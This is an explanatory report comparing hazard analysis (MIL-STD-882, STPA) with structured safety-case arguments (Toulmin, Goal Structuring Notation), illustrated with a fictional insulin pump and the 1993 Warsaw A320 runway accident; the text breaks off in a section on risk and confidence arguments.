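# Hazard analysis versus structured argument as the core of system safety assurance

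## What the dispute is about

System safety assurance is the branch of engineering concerned with whether the people who build, license and use a dangerous system, such as an aircraft, a chemical plant or a medical device, have good grounds for thinking it safe. Engineers in the field agree that somebody must search for the ways a system could cause harm and then do something about them. They disagree about what else confidence requires. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, and others want confidence to rest on the search and on the protections that designers build in because of it. Their opponents, many of them British, think there must also be a written argument that explains why the results of the search make the system safe enough and that an outsider can check. Engineers call such an argument, together with its evidence, a safety case.

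### An insulin pump and its hazards

An insulin infusion pump helps illustrate the vocabulary. It delivers controlled doses of insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, to a person with diabetes. Too much or too little insulin can kill.

Losses are outcomes that stakeholders want to avoid, such as death and injury. Leveson's *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with the worst conditions in the environment. Dangerously low blood sugar fits this definition. A patient who is awake and notices the symptoms can eat something sweet and come to no harm, but one who is asleep and alone may die. Blood sugar counts as a system state if the system includes the patient, as it does in the 2014 guidance on infusion pumps from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The guidance treats the patient,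 the user and the surroundings as parts of the system along with the device.

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for a system's hazards, their causes and the controls they need. For an insulin pump, an analyst might start from low blood sugar and work back to the ways a patient could receive too much insulin. The FDA gives manufacturers a long list of causes to consider. If the pump sits well above the point where the tube enters the body, insulin can flow in unintentionally. If the pump's record of past doses becomes corrupt, the user loses track of them. A user may also forget an earlier dose and request another, giving the patient too much insulin even though the pump is working correctly. For each cause, the designers look for a control, such as a mechanism that blocks free flow or a software limit on the dose. They record the results in a hazard log, which tracks each hazard's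 assessed risk, controls and status.

The safety case uses the same material for a different purpose. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment, and it sets out the claims, the reasoning that links them and the evidence that supports them. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) works through a simplified case for an insulin pump, whose top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". A design document specifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable, a test familiar from British safety law. The hazard log lists three hazards (low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection), and Hawkins writes a claim for each, which evidence must eventually support.

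Suppose the log entry for free flow records that the team fitted a valve, tested it and closed the item. Someone writing a safety case would also have to explain why those tests cover the positions in which people wear the pump, and why the list of hazards should be considered complete. A large part of the dispute is about whether that extra explanation is worth the effort.

### Two origins

System safety engineering, the discipline of identifying hazards early and eliminating or controlling them through design and operation, developed in the American armed forces and aerospace industry. Leveson, who is a party to the dispute, recounts its origins in *Safety III* (2020). Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died. Investigators blamed most of the accidents on pilots, but many aeronautical engineers doubted this and argued that designers had to build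 safety into an aircraft as they did performance or structural strength.

Ballistic missiles had no pilots, so their accidents could not be blamed on pilot error. To save time, the Air Force built its early missiles and their launch sites while tests and crew training were still going on. It made every designer and manager responsible for safety but didn't make safety anyone's specific job. Problems at the interfaces between parts went unnoticed until it was too late. Within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet becoming operational, four of its 71 missiles had blown up in their silos. Fixing the design would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the weapon after less than two years, instead of the planned ten or more. Engineers had previously relied on "fly-fix-fly", which meant investigating each crash and preventing a repetition. This was too expensive for missiles and, with nuclear weapons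 involved, unacceptable. In 1966 the Department of Defense issued a directive requiring a system safety programme on every development or modification contract.

One principle Leveson draws from this history is that safety is a property of the whole system, so a serious accident can happen even when every component works as specified, as with the forgotten insulin dose. Another is that engineers should build safety in from the start rather than add it to a finished design or try to assure it afterwards. According to Leveson, 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related design decisions are made in the concept stage. If that is even roughly right, an analysis that starts after that stage can influence few of them.

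The safety case came from British regulation. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, and Hawkins connects its growth with the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into Piper Alpha, decided that prescriptive rules were not enough on their own, and since the early 1990s British offshore operators have had to submit a safety case to the regulator. Wilkinson, a former British offshore regulator, defends Cullen's decision in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He argues that rule-makers could never have kept pace with the technology and that offshore installations differ too much for a single set of rules. Cullen nonetheless wanted prescriptive rules as well as safety cases, and the British and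 Australian regimes still combine them.

Early safety cases were largely narratives about how a plant worked and how its operators dealt with its hazards. Safety cases began to include explicit arguments in the 1990s. Habli and colleagues credit two groups with the conceptual work: Tim Kelly and John McDermid at the University of York, and Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield at Adelard, a consultancy Bloomfield had founded with Peter Froome to put ideas about assurance and structured safety cases into practice (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). Both groups drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s had analysed everyday arguments into a claim, the data behind it, the "warrant" that connects the two, and the exceptions that would defeat the claim. York first tried to apply Toulmin's scheme directly, but the industrial users wanted to show their reasoning at several levels of detail,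 according to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research. York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for safety arguments, to meet that need.

These founders also intended engineers to begin the argument before the product was finished. Bishop and Bloomfield, whom Habli and colleagues quote, wanted work on the safety case to be "an integral part of the overall system development". Engineers in both traditions are therefore supposed to start early.

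### The two positions

Leveson took up the subject while advising the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing safety cases as the remedy. After reading what she could find on them, she wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She later summarised her objections in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on an email list for safety engineers. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find support for that conclusion and overlook other evidence, and that reviewers are prone to the same confirmation bias. In her view, engineers who must carry out a prescribed process are not free to choose what they show in this way. She therefore prefers MIL-STD-882, an American defence standard that requires a set of tasks, including hazard analysis, and a plan for applying them.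 She does not call it perfect, but considers it better than asking companies to meet goals when engineers lack the methods to tell whether a design will meet them. In her July 2020 white paper on safety assurance and GSN, described briefly in *Nancy's White Papers*, she criticises the effort that people put into assuring a system after they have designed it. In *Design and Assurance of Control Software* (2025), she calls software assurance very expensive and limited in power.

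Defenders of structured argument point to the problems that arise when nobody writes the argument down. Kelly (2011), in *Safety Cases*, points out that a reviewer can hardly judge whether the evidence is complete when it is scattered across many documents and the reasoning stays in the engineers' heads. The developers also know more about their product than the regulator does, and the evidence they submit contains assumptions and judgements that somebody ought to state and defend. On this view, a prescribed process also relies on an argument that its tasks are enough for the system, but the people who follow the process may never see that argument. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, argues that confidence in a system should rest on justified beliefs about the system and its environment, and that a structured argument grounded on evidence is a way to develop and record the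 justification. Hazard analysis remains indispensable, and Hawkins's argument for the pump needs a hazard log from its first line.

Defenders of safety cases concede a good deal. Hawkins accepts that confirmation bias, arguments written after the fact and safety cases that amount to paperwork are real weaknesses of current practice, and he offers his method as a remedy. Habli and colleagues reject the premise that engineers only ever produce safety cases at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. The two sides still disagree about whether these faults come from bad practice or from arguing for safety at all. Better methods and tougher reviewers could correct bad practice, but if the arguing itself is at fault, improving the argument might only make a wrong conclusion more persuasive.

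### Which safety case, and which question

Some of the disagreement is about what "safety case" means. Leveson complained in 2011 that many different definitions were in use, and in her own paper she limited the term to an argument for why the system is safe. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld, replying to Leveson in the 2014 thread, collected several others. The law of England and Wales had one set of required contents for an offshore installation's safety case and another for a railway's. In British nuclear guidance, a safety case was a set of documents about radiological hazards and the measures against them. In a European standard for railway signalling, it was a documented demonstration that a product meets its specified safety requirements. Of these definitions, only the Ministry of Defence's referred to a structured argument. York's own researchers had admitted in *Safety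 Case Development* that there was no definitive statement of what constitutes a safety case.

Les Chambers, another member of the list, told Leveson about a safety case he had written for an environmental control system on an underground railway in Asia. It set out what the team had planned, what it did and where the evidence was. Most of the detail stayed in the hazard log, which Chambers called the core artefact for safety on the project, and his last task was to check that the team had closed every hazard in it. Leveson did not object to this. She answered that everyone writes a final report and that it needs no special name or argumentation. She objected to safety cases in which a company decides for itself how to meet a safety goal and then argues that it has met it. So the dispute is about the explicit argument, and a document called a "safety case" may contain little of one.

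People in these exchanges also shift between asking what work makes a system safe, what justifies believing that it is safe, and what a regulator should demand. These questions can have different answers. A mechanism that blocks free flow makes an insulin pump safer whether or not anyone records why it works. If the pump's makers never tested that mechanism, they could lack good grounds for believing the pump is safe even if it is. And a regulator with few staff might reasonably decline to judge free-form arguments even if such arguments gave the best grounds for belief.

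Several of Leveson's objections concern only the regulator. Leveson counted about 60 American inspectors for 3,500 offshore installations, against roughly 100 Norwegian officials for 105, and concluded that the United States could never staff a regime in which officials must assess whatever argument a company sends them. She also reported that some American companies were promoting safety cases because they hoped to avoid the hazard analysis that existing standards required. Wilkinson replies that compliance was neither cheap nor easy for British operators. Even if Leveson is right on both counts, these objections show only that American regulators should keep their prescribed processes. They do not settle whether a pump's designers would learn anything from writing out the argument.

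This report is about what makes a system safe and what justifies believing it is safe, and it covers regulation only where it bears on those questions. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at York, sorted the complaints in the exchange with Leveson and noted that several depended on the rules and industry habits surrounding a safety case. The charge that an explicit argument increases confirmation bias is within this report's subject because, if true, it would apply to every meaning of "safety case". Rae singled it out as the one on which the participants had a scientific disagreement.

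## How hazard analysis finds and controls dangers

### The tasks in MIL-STD-882

Leveson prefers MIL-STD-882, an American defence standard, to safety cases. Its current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the 2012 revision, 882E, with one set of changes. *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (Hales, 2023) connects those changes with the Pentagon's plan for reducing harm to civilians.

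Walker (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, describes the standard's previous revision, from 2000, as performance-based, meaning that it stated what contractors had to achieve and left the method to them. The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012) restored detailed task descriptions after requests from government and industry. The tasks include a preliminary list of hazards, separate analyses of the subsystems and of the whole system, and a safety assessment report, but each applies only if the contract names it. If a contract names none, only the standard's definitions and a core process apply.

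In the core process, engineers document their approach, identify hazards, assess the risk of each and choose measures to reduce it. They implement these measures and verify that they work. Someone with the right authority then accepts the remaining risk, and the team keeps managing it for as long as the system is in service. All of this goes into a hazard log, which the standard calls a hazard tracking system and which both the contractor and the government can read.

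Risk combines the severity of a mishap (the standard's word for an event that causes a loss) with its probability. A mishap falls in the worst severity category, catastrophic, if it causes a single death or damage of $10 million or more. Probability runs from frequent down to improbable, which generally means less than one in a million, and a separate level, eliminated, covers hazards that no longer exist. A matrix assigns a level of risk to each combination of severity and probability.

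| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The standard is meant for defence systems, but an insulin pump can illustrate how it works. If a pump sits too high, insulin can flow freely into the patient and cause dangerously low blood sugar. This can kill, so its severity is catastrophic. If the team thinks that, without any protection, a patient is likely to be harmed this way at some time in a pump's life, the probability is occasional and the risk is high. A valve that makes the mishap unlikely but still possible lowers the probability to remote and the risk to serious. If the probability fell to improbable, the risk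 would be medium, and only eliminating the hazard would lower it further. The standard also describes each probability level for a whole fleet, and for a fleet "remote" means that the mishap can reasonably be expected to occur. A company that sells 100,000 pumps and rates free flow as remote is in effect predicting that free flow will harm somebody.

Engineers look for measures in a fixed order, which starts with the most effective. The pump examples are illustrations.

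1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design. A pump worn directly on the skin, with no long tube, cannot sit well above the point where the insulin goes in.
2. Alter the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, for example by holding the insulin in small separate chambers so that a leak releases only a little.
3. Add an engineered feature or device, such as a valve that blocks free flow.
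4. Add a warning device, such as an alarm that sounds if insulin moves while the motor is off.
5. Use labels, procedures, training or protective equipment, such as an instruction to keep the pump below the infusion site.

Engineers should avoid relying on instructions and training alone for catastrophic and critical hazards, because training cannot move a hazard to the eliminated level.

The team then has to verify by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection that the valve is in the product and works. Before anyone uses the system, an official designated under a separate Pentagon instruction accepts the remaining risk. If the risk is serious or high, a representative of the users must also formally agree. Changing the estimated likelihood of free flow from remote to improbable would therefore remove the need for the users' agreement.

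Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on Leveson's own method of hazard analysis, object that nobody can know how likely a hazard is before there is a detailed design, or even afterwards if the system relies heavily on software. They report that engineers on real projects often dismissed hazards as marginal or extremely unlikely even though these had plausible causes. MIL-STD-882E makes some allowance for this by grading software according to how much autonomy and control it has, and setting the depth of analysis and testing to match. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) finds little in the standard about which specific measures go with which level of risk, and draws on a car industry standard instead. Leveson seems to like MIL-STD-882 for the work it requires rather than for its risk matrix.

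### Fault trees and failure modes

The core process requires systematic analysis but does not specify a technique. Two techniques from the mid-twentieth century are still widely used.

Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event, such as "the pump delivers too much insulin", and works backwards. The analyst writes the event at the top and asks what could directly cause it. An OR gate joins the causes if any one of them would be enough, and an AND gate joins them if they must all occur together. The analyst repeats the question for each cause until reaching basic events, which are usually component failures. *An introduction to fault tree analysis* explains that the tree yields "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event. One of these for the pump might be a valve stuck open together with a pump worn too high. The tree can also give a probability.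 If (to invent some figures) the valve is stuck open on one day in 10,000 and the pump is too high on one day in five, this combination occurs on about one day in 50,000, provided the two events are independent.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the components, writes down every way each one could fail, and works out the effect on the rest of the system. The pump's valve could stick open, which allows free flow, or stick shut, which cuts off the insulin and lets blood sugar rise. FMEA covers single failures thoroughly, but it can miss dangerous combinations because it usually considers failures one at a time. NASA nevertheless relied on it and other qualitative methods for years. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation had produced an unacceptably low probability of mission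 success, which put the agency off quantitative risk analysis until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Leveson objects that both techniques mainly find component failures. An analyst breaks the system into parts, asks how each part or event could go wrong, and combines the answers. Leveson and Thomas argue that this is accurate only if the parts operate independently, behave in the system as they do on their own, and do not affect one another through feedback loops or other indirect routes. These assumptions were close enough for older electromechanical equipment. But software does what its developers wrote rather than wearing out or breaking at random, and its problems usually arise because they wrote the wrong thing for the situation.

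Fault tree specialists have long recognised the "command fault", in which a component works properly but at the wrong moment because it received the wrong signal. An analyst can therefore put "software commands a dose when blood sugar is low" into a tree and look for its causes. But the technique gives little help in thinking of that event, and there is no failure rate to assign to it.

### The Warsaw accident

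The crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 shows the kind of problem Leveson has in mind. The flight from Frankfurt landed in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the two pilots and one of the 64 passengers died.

Some of the devices that quickly slow an airliner after landing are dangerous in flight, so the A320 blocked them until its sensors indicated that it was on the ground. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) sets out the rules. The thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards, would deploy only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift, needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above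 72 knots on both sides. The wheel brakes had a separate rule that also depended on wheel speed.

Air traffic control had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so they added 20 knots to their approach speed, as the manual recommended. They banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind. By then a storm front was passing over the airfield and they had a tailwind of about 18 knots. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings were still carrying much of the weight, and the left gear did not register contact until nine seconds later, 1,525 metres along. Until then the pilots had no spoilers or reversers, and the wheel brakes did not respond when they tried them. The brakes took effect about four seconds after the left gear came down. The aircraft slid over a layer of water and left the runway at 72 knots.

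According to the investigators, the braking logic worked as specified. To prevent braking in the air, its designers had chosen compressed shock absorbers and spinning wheels as signs that an aircraft is on the ground. In this landing the signs came late, so the logic also prevented braking on the runway until they appeared.

Software was not the only factor in the Warsaw accident. The investigators criticised the crew for ignoring a cockpit display of the tailwind and for trying to brake when they could have aborted the landing. Three of the four main tyres were considerably worn. The flaw in the rules is also much easier to see in hindsight. Leveson and Thomas include a crosswind landing and wheels sliding on a wet runway among the possible causes in their aircraft brake example, but they wrote it 25 years after the accident. The accident is good evidence that a system can kill people even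 when its control logic works as specified. It is harder to say whether Leveson's method would have caught the flaw in advance. Comparisons of the methods on the same system, discussed later, address that question more directly.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative begins with a different account of why accidents happen, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Leveson restated it for engineers in the chemical industry in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (April 2026). On this account, a system stays safe as long as its behaviour keeps within certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Controllers enforce these constraints. They may be software or people, including operators, managers and regulators. Each controller chooses its commands using a process model, its current picture of whatever it controls, and feedback keeps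 that picture up to date. If the feedback is wrong, late or missing, a controller can give a dangerous command that would have been correct had the picture been accurate. At Warsaw, the controller's process model showed the aircraft as still in flight.

Component failures remain in the model as one way control can break down. But Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. As operators restarted a reactor, an unexpected reaction produced gas. A protection system closed the route to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could relieve it, and the reactor exploded even though the protective devices had all worked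 as designed.

She presents this as an extension of the older thinking. She praises HAZOP, the most common method in the chemical industry, which looks for deviations from intended operation as well as failures. She says that scientific comparisons of her method with HAZOP are only beginning and that the field needs more of them. She argues that the industry will have to update its tools even if STAMP turns out not to be the answer.

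### Four steps on an insulin pump

Leveson built the hazard analysis method System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on this model. The following example applies the instructions in Leveson and Thomas to an insulin pump. The pump, its specifications and all the numbers are fictional. A sensor under the patient's skin measures glucose every five minutes and sends the reading by radio to dosing software in the pump. The software provides a steady background supply of insulin and adds a correction dose when blood sugar is too high.

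The analysis starts with losses and hazards. Here the loss is death or injury to the patient, and the analysis needs only two hazards, dangerously low blood sugar and dangerously high blood sugar. Sensor failure is not listed because it is a possible cause of a hazard, and analysts who start from causes tend to overlook other causes. Analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint on the system, for instance that blood sugar must not become dangerously low. They can also add constraints for when prevention fails, such as a requirement to detect low blood sugar and respond to it.

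In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. At the top, a doctor sets the target blood sugar and the dose limits. The patient enters meals, can request or cancel a dose and can stop the pump. The dosing software commands the motor, which pushes insulin into the body. Glucose readings go up to the software, the screen and alarms inform the patient, and the doctor reviews the stored records every few months. The analyst also notes what information each controller needs, which for the software includes the current blood sugar and the amount of insulin still active from earlier doses. Drawing the structure can already expose a gap. In this pump, the software gets no confirmation that insulin has reached the body, so a blocked tube would make its record of active insulin wrong.

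In the third step, analysts identify how each command could be unsafe. There are four kinds of unsafe control action, and "deliver insulin" can be unsafe in all four ways.

| How the command goes wrong | Example for "deliver insulin" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software commands no correction dose when blood sugar is high and rising. | High blood sugar |
| Given | The software commands a correction dose when blood sugar is near normal and falling. | Low blood sugar |
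| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software commands the dose for a meal hours after the patient ate, when blood sugar is already coming down. | Low blood sugar |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The software keeps up a raised rate of delivery after blood sugar has returned to target. | Low blood sugar |

The context in each entry has to describe the actual conditions. "When the software has an outdated reading" would be a mistake, because it gives a reason for the unsafe command, and analysts look for reasons in the next step. Analysts also list an unsafe control action even if the design already has a safeguard against it, because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard might fail or be inadequate. They then turn each entry into a constraint on the controller. For example, the software must not command a correction dose when blood sugar is near normal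 and falling.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how harm could occur. A controller might give an unsafe command because it has broken down, because its algorithm is flawed, because another controller sent it a bad instruction, or because its process model does not match reality. Harm can also occur without an unsafe command. The pump might fail to carry out a correct command, or insulin might flow when the software has not commanded it, as in free flow.

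### One loss scenario in full

Blood sugar is measured here in millimoles per litre (mmol/L). A level below 4 is low, and one below 3 is dangerous. The fictional pump has a target of 6, and its software assumes that one unit of insulin lowers this patient's level by 2.5.

The specification allows the radio link to drop out for up to 30 minutes because the patient's body can block the signal. During a dropout, the software may use the last reading if it is no more than 30 minutes old. An alarm sounds after 30 minutes without a reading. The designers considered a shorter delay, but they expected patients to switch off an alarm that kept waking them unnecessarily.

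At 10 pm the sensor measures 11 mmol/L. The patient, who has been out for a run, goes to bed and lies on the sensor, and the link drops out. The exercise and the insulin from dinner bring the blood sugar down fast, to 7 by 10.25. The software then calculates a scheduled correction from its latest reading, which is still 11 and, at 25 minutes old, still valid. Getting from 11 to 6 takes a fall of 5, so the software commands two units of insulin, and the pump delivers exactly that. But the true level is 7, so a fall of 5 would take it to 2. At 10.28 the patient turns over and the link comes back. The software now has a correct reading and gives no further correction, but it cannot remove the insulin already delivered, which will keep working for hours. The signal alarm has not sounded because the dropout was too short. A separate alarm for low blood sugar may sound later, when the patient could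 be too deeply asleep or too confused to respond.

Every part met its specification. The sensor was accurate, the link was out for less than the permitted time, and the software used a reading it was allowed to use. The unsafe control action, a correction dose when blood sugar was near normal and falling, occurred because the value in the software no longer matched the patient's actual blood sugar. A good FMEA might find the same problem by starting from "loss of radio signal", though an analyst looking for failures could reasonably pass over a dropout the specification permits.

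The scenario leads to a more exact safety constraint. The software must not command a correction dose that could make blood sugar dangerously low, allowing for how far it may have fallen since the last measurement. Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a particular solution into a constraint, because that can close off better ones. In this case the team could shorten the time for which a reading stays valid, or it could make the software allow for the reading's age. Suppose it chooses the second option and takes 0.2 mmol/L per minute as the fastest plausible fall. If *G* is the last reading and *t* is its age in minutes, the correction in units of insulin becomes

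dose = (*G* − 0.2*t* − 6) / 2.5

or zero if the result is negative. A fresh reading of 11 still produces two units. After 25 minutes the software assumes that the level has fallen by 5, to 6, and gives nothing.

To test the change, engineers can connect the pump to a simulated patient. They supply a reading of 11, cut the radio link, let the simulated blood sugar fall to 7 over 25 minutes and trigger a correction. The pump passes if it delivers no correction dose. The old software should fail, which would confirm that the test can detect the problem. The engineers should then repeat the test with gaps of other lengths and with readings that arrive late. If the software counted a reading's age from when it arrived rather than when it was taken, it would treat a late reading as fresh.

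After this change, the pump gives less insulin during a dropout, so a patient whose blood sugar really is still high will wait longer for treatment. The team therefore has to return to the unsafe control action in which the software gives no correction dose when one is needed, and decide how long a wait is tolerable.

### Where the method depends on judgement

One of the first choices STPA leaves to analysts is where to draw the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas call a system an abstraction conceived by the analyst, and they recommend including whatever the designers have some control over. Analysts could still disagree about the pump's boundary. If another company makes the glucose sensor, the team might treat its readings as an outside input and never ask how late they can arrive. The team might also leave out a partner who sleeps in the same room and would hear the alarm.

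The control model also leaves things out. An arrow labelled "glucose" from the body to the software doesn't show that the sensor measures fluid in the tissue under the skin, where glucose lags several minutes behind the blood. The repaired software counts a reading's age from the moment of measurement, so it would still slightly understate how old the information is. A more detailed model would show this lag, but someone has to decide that it is worth including. Control structures also show little about physical layout, such as which components sit close together or how a fire would spread.

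Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds of unsafe control action as "provably complete". Even if they are right, the proof covers the ways a command can be wrong, not the contexts in which somebody might give it. Analysts still have to think of those contexts themselves, such as people going running before bed. Before the Moerdijk explosion, everybody involved believed that the liquid used to warm the reactor could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. Leveson counts the hazard analysts' mistaken belief among the important causes. An STPA team that shared it would probably have left out the reaction as well. Her remedy is to identify the assumptions behind an analysis and watch for changes that undermine them. This would have worked at Moerdijk if someone had thought to list the catalyst's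 composition as an assumption and then checked for changes to it.

Finally, analysts have to decide when to stop. According to Leveson and Thomas, a scenario with missing feedback as a cause is unfinished until it explains why the feedback was missing. But that explanation has causes too. The software used an old reading because the specification allowed 30 minutes, which somebody had thought too short for blood sugar to change much. Analysts could then ask who reviewed that judgement and on what evidence. Several of the handbook's lists of causes are open-ended, finishing with "Etc." STPA does not rank scenarios by probability, so analysts cannot stop at some threshold of likelihood. In practice they probably stop when they have found causes that designers can address, or when time runs out. Two competent teams could stop at different points. Their hazard logs would list the scenarios each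 had found, but readers would not know why either team thought it had looked far enough unless the team had recorded its reasons.

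## How an argument organises hazard analysis results

Structured arguments are meant to record the reasons that a hazard log usually leaves out, so that an outsider can trace the claim that a system is safe down to a particular test.

### Toulmin's scheme and Goal Structuring Notation

Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into six parts, and Hawkins takes this division as the foundation of every notation for safety arguments. Suppose the makers of an insulin pump claim that an outdated glucose reading will not cause it to overdose a patient. Their data might be the results of tests on a simulated patient. The warrant, which connects the data to the claim, is that a pump that behaves safely with the simulated patient will also do so with a real one. The backing for this warrant could be a study comparing the simulator with real patients. A qualifier, such as "very probably", gives the strength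 of the claim. A rebuttal describes circumstances in which the claim would be false, such as a patient's blood sugar falling faster than it did in any simulation. Safety arguments are mostly inductive, meaning the evidence makes the conclusion likely but does not prove it.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents an argument as a diagram. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (Safety-Critical Systems Club Assurance Case Working Group, 2021) defines six main elements. The examples here are for an insulin pump.

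| Element | Shape | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The pump is adequately safe for routine use. |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How smaller claims support a larger one | Argue over each identified hazard |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Results of the simulated dropout test |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information needed to interpret a claim or strategy | The hazard log |
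| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | Blood sugar falls by no more than 0.2 mmol/L a minute. |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for choosing a claim or strategy | Arguing over hazards is accepted practice. |

Solid-headed arrows run from a claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run to its context, assumptions and justifications. The standard forbids loops, so that no claim can support itself. One claim may support several others, so the structure is not strictly a tree, though people often call it one.

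In GSN, the reasoning is in the claims. The working group compares a strategy to a note between two lines of algebra, such as "divide both sides by y", which helps the reader check a step but is not part of the equation. It also warns that putting an argument into GSN does not make it true. GSN had no separate symbol for challenges to an argument until the 2021 version.

### The top of the pump's argument

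Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis at York set out six steps for building an argument from the top down. Hawkins applies them to the pump as follows.

1. State the claim. The pump is adequately safe for routine use. Hawkins puts this forward as something to find out, not something to take for granted.
2. Define its terms. Context elements point to the design document, the user's guide and the definition of "adequately safe", under which every risk must be as low as reasonably practicable.
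3. Choose a strategy. Given that definition, the obvious one is to argue over the hazards one at a time.
4. Define the strategy's terms. "Identified credible hazards" are those in the hazard log.
5. Carry out the strategy. The log's three entries give three new claims, on hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar), hyperglycaemia (high blood sugar) and infection. Each claim goes back to step 1.
6. Cite the evidence, once a claim is specific enough for evidence to support it directly.

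The definition of "safe" in step 2 affects what the developers have to show lower in the argument. The working group would let an author leave "safe" undefined at the top, on the grounds that the rest of the argument shows what it means. Under Hawkins's definition, the developers have to support the claim about hypoglycaemia by showing that the risk is low and explaining why it would be unreasonable to reduce it further. For the fictional pump used earlier to illustrate STPA, they would have to defend the 30-minute delay before the signal alarm sounds. Someone could close the hazard log entry without writing that defence down.

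### One branch down to a test result

Hawkins does not take the claim about hypoglycaemia any further, but Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues had already developed the same branch for another imaginary pump in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. They split the risk of excess insulin by whether the pump is supplying background insulin, giving a meal or correction dose, or priming. They then divided the meal and correction doses into commanded and uncommanded ones. A context element defines commanded doses as those given at the times and in the amounts the patient requested.

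This definition would not suit a pump that gives correction doses automatically. The patient has not requested such a dose, so it would count as uncommanded and be grouped with leaks, even though the software commanded it. Anyone reusing the argument for such a pump would need a different definition or a different split. But the diagram shows the definition next to the claim, where a reviewer may notice the problem.

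For the automatic pump, it is simpler to follow the results of STPA. In the outdated-reading scenario, the software calculates a correction from a reading taken 25 minutes earlier, before the radio link dropped out. If the team has changed the software and it has passed the team's test, the branch might look like this, with each claim supporting the one above it.

| Element | Content | Where it comes from |
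|---|---|---|
| Claim | The risk of hypoglycaemia is as low as reasonably practicable. | Hazard |
| Claim | The software does not command a correction dose when blood sugar is near normal and falling. | Unsafe control action |
| Claim | An outdated reading cannot lead the software to command such a dose. | Loss scenario |
| Claim | The software commands no correction that could make blood sugar dangerously low, allowing for any fall since the last measurement. | Safety constraint |
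| Claim | Before calculating a dose, the software lowers its last reading by 0.2 mmol/L for every minute of the reading's age. | Design change |
| Assumption | Blood sugar falls by no more than 0.2 mmol/L a minute. | Design change |
| Evidence | After a simulated 25-minute dropout, the old software gave two units and the new software gave none. | Test |

A full argument would need similar branches for every other unsafe control action and scenario that could lead to low blood sugar. It would also need a claim that reducing the risk further is not reasonably practicable.

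With only a hazard log, the team could stop here, having found a cause, changed the software and passed a test. To complete the argument, they also have to explain why each claim follows from the one below it, and in this branch one claim does not. The constraint rules out any correction that could make blood sugar dangerously low, but the design change accounts only for how far the level has already fallen, not for how far it will still fall. Suppose the correction had been due at 10 pm, when the reading of 11 mmol/L was fresh. The software would have given two units, enough to lower the level by 5, and the patient's evening run and the insulin from dinner would have lowered it by another 4. The level would have ended up at 2, as in the original scenario, even though the reading was current. The test doesn't cover this case because it always starts with a dropout.

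The software keeps a record of insulin that is still active, so the designers could make it subtract that insulin's expected effect, but it has no information about the run. An STPA team might have found the same flaw without a written argument, by considering corrections given when blood sugar is high but falling fast. But writing the argument requires someone to explain why the formula satisfies the constraint, and that person has a fair chance of noticing that it doesn't.

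### Risk arguments and confidence arguments

The table doesn't cover the quality of the test or the people who compiled the hazard list, and Hawkins and colleagues would keep such information out of it. They had noticed that people writing safety cases tended to include anything that might affect safety. This made the arguments long and rambling, and reviewers could easily overlook a gap.

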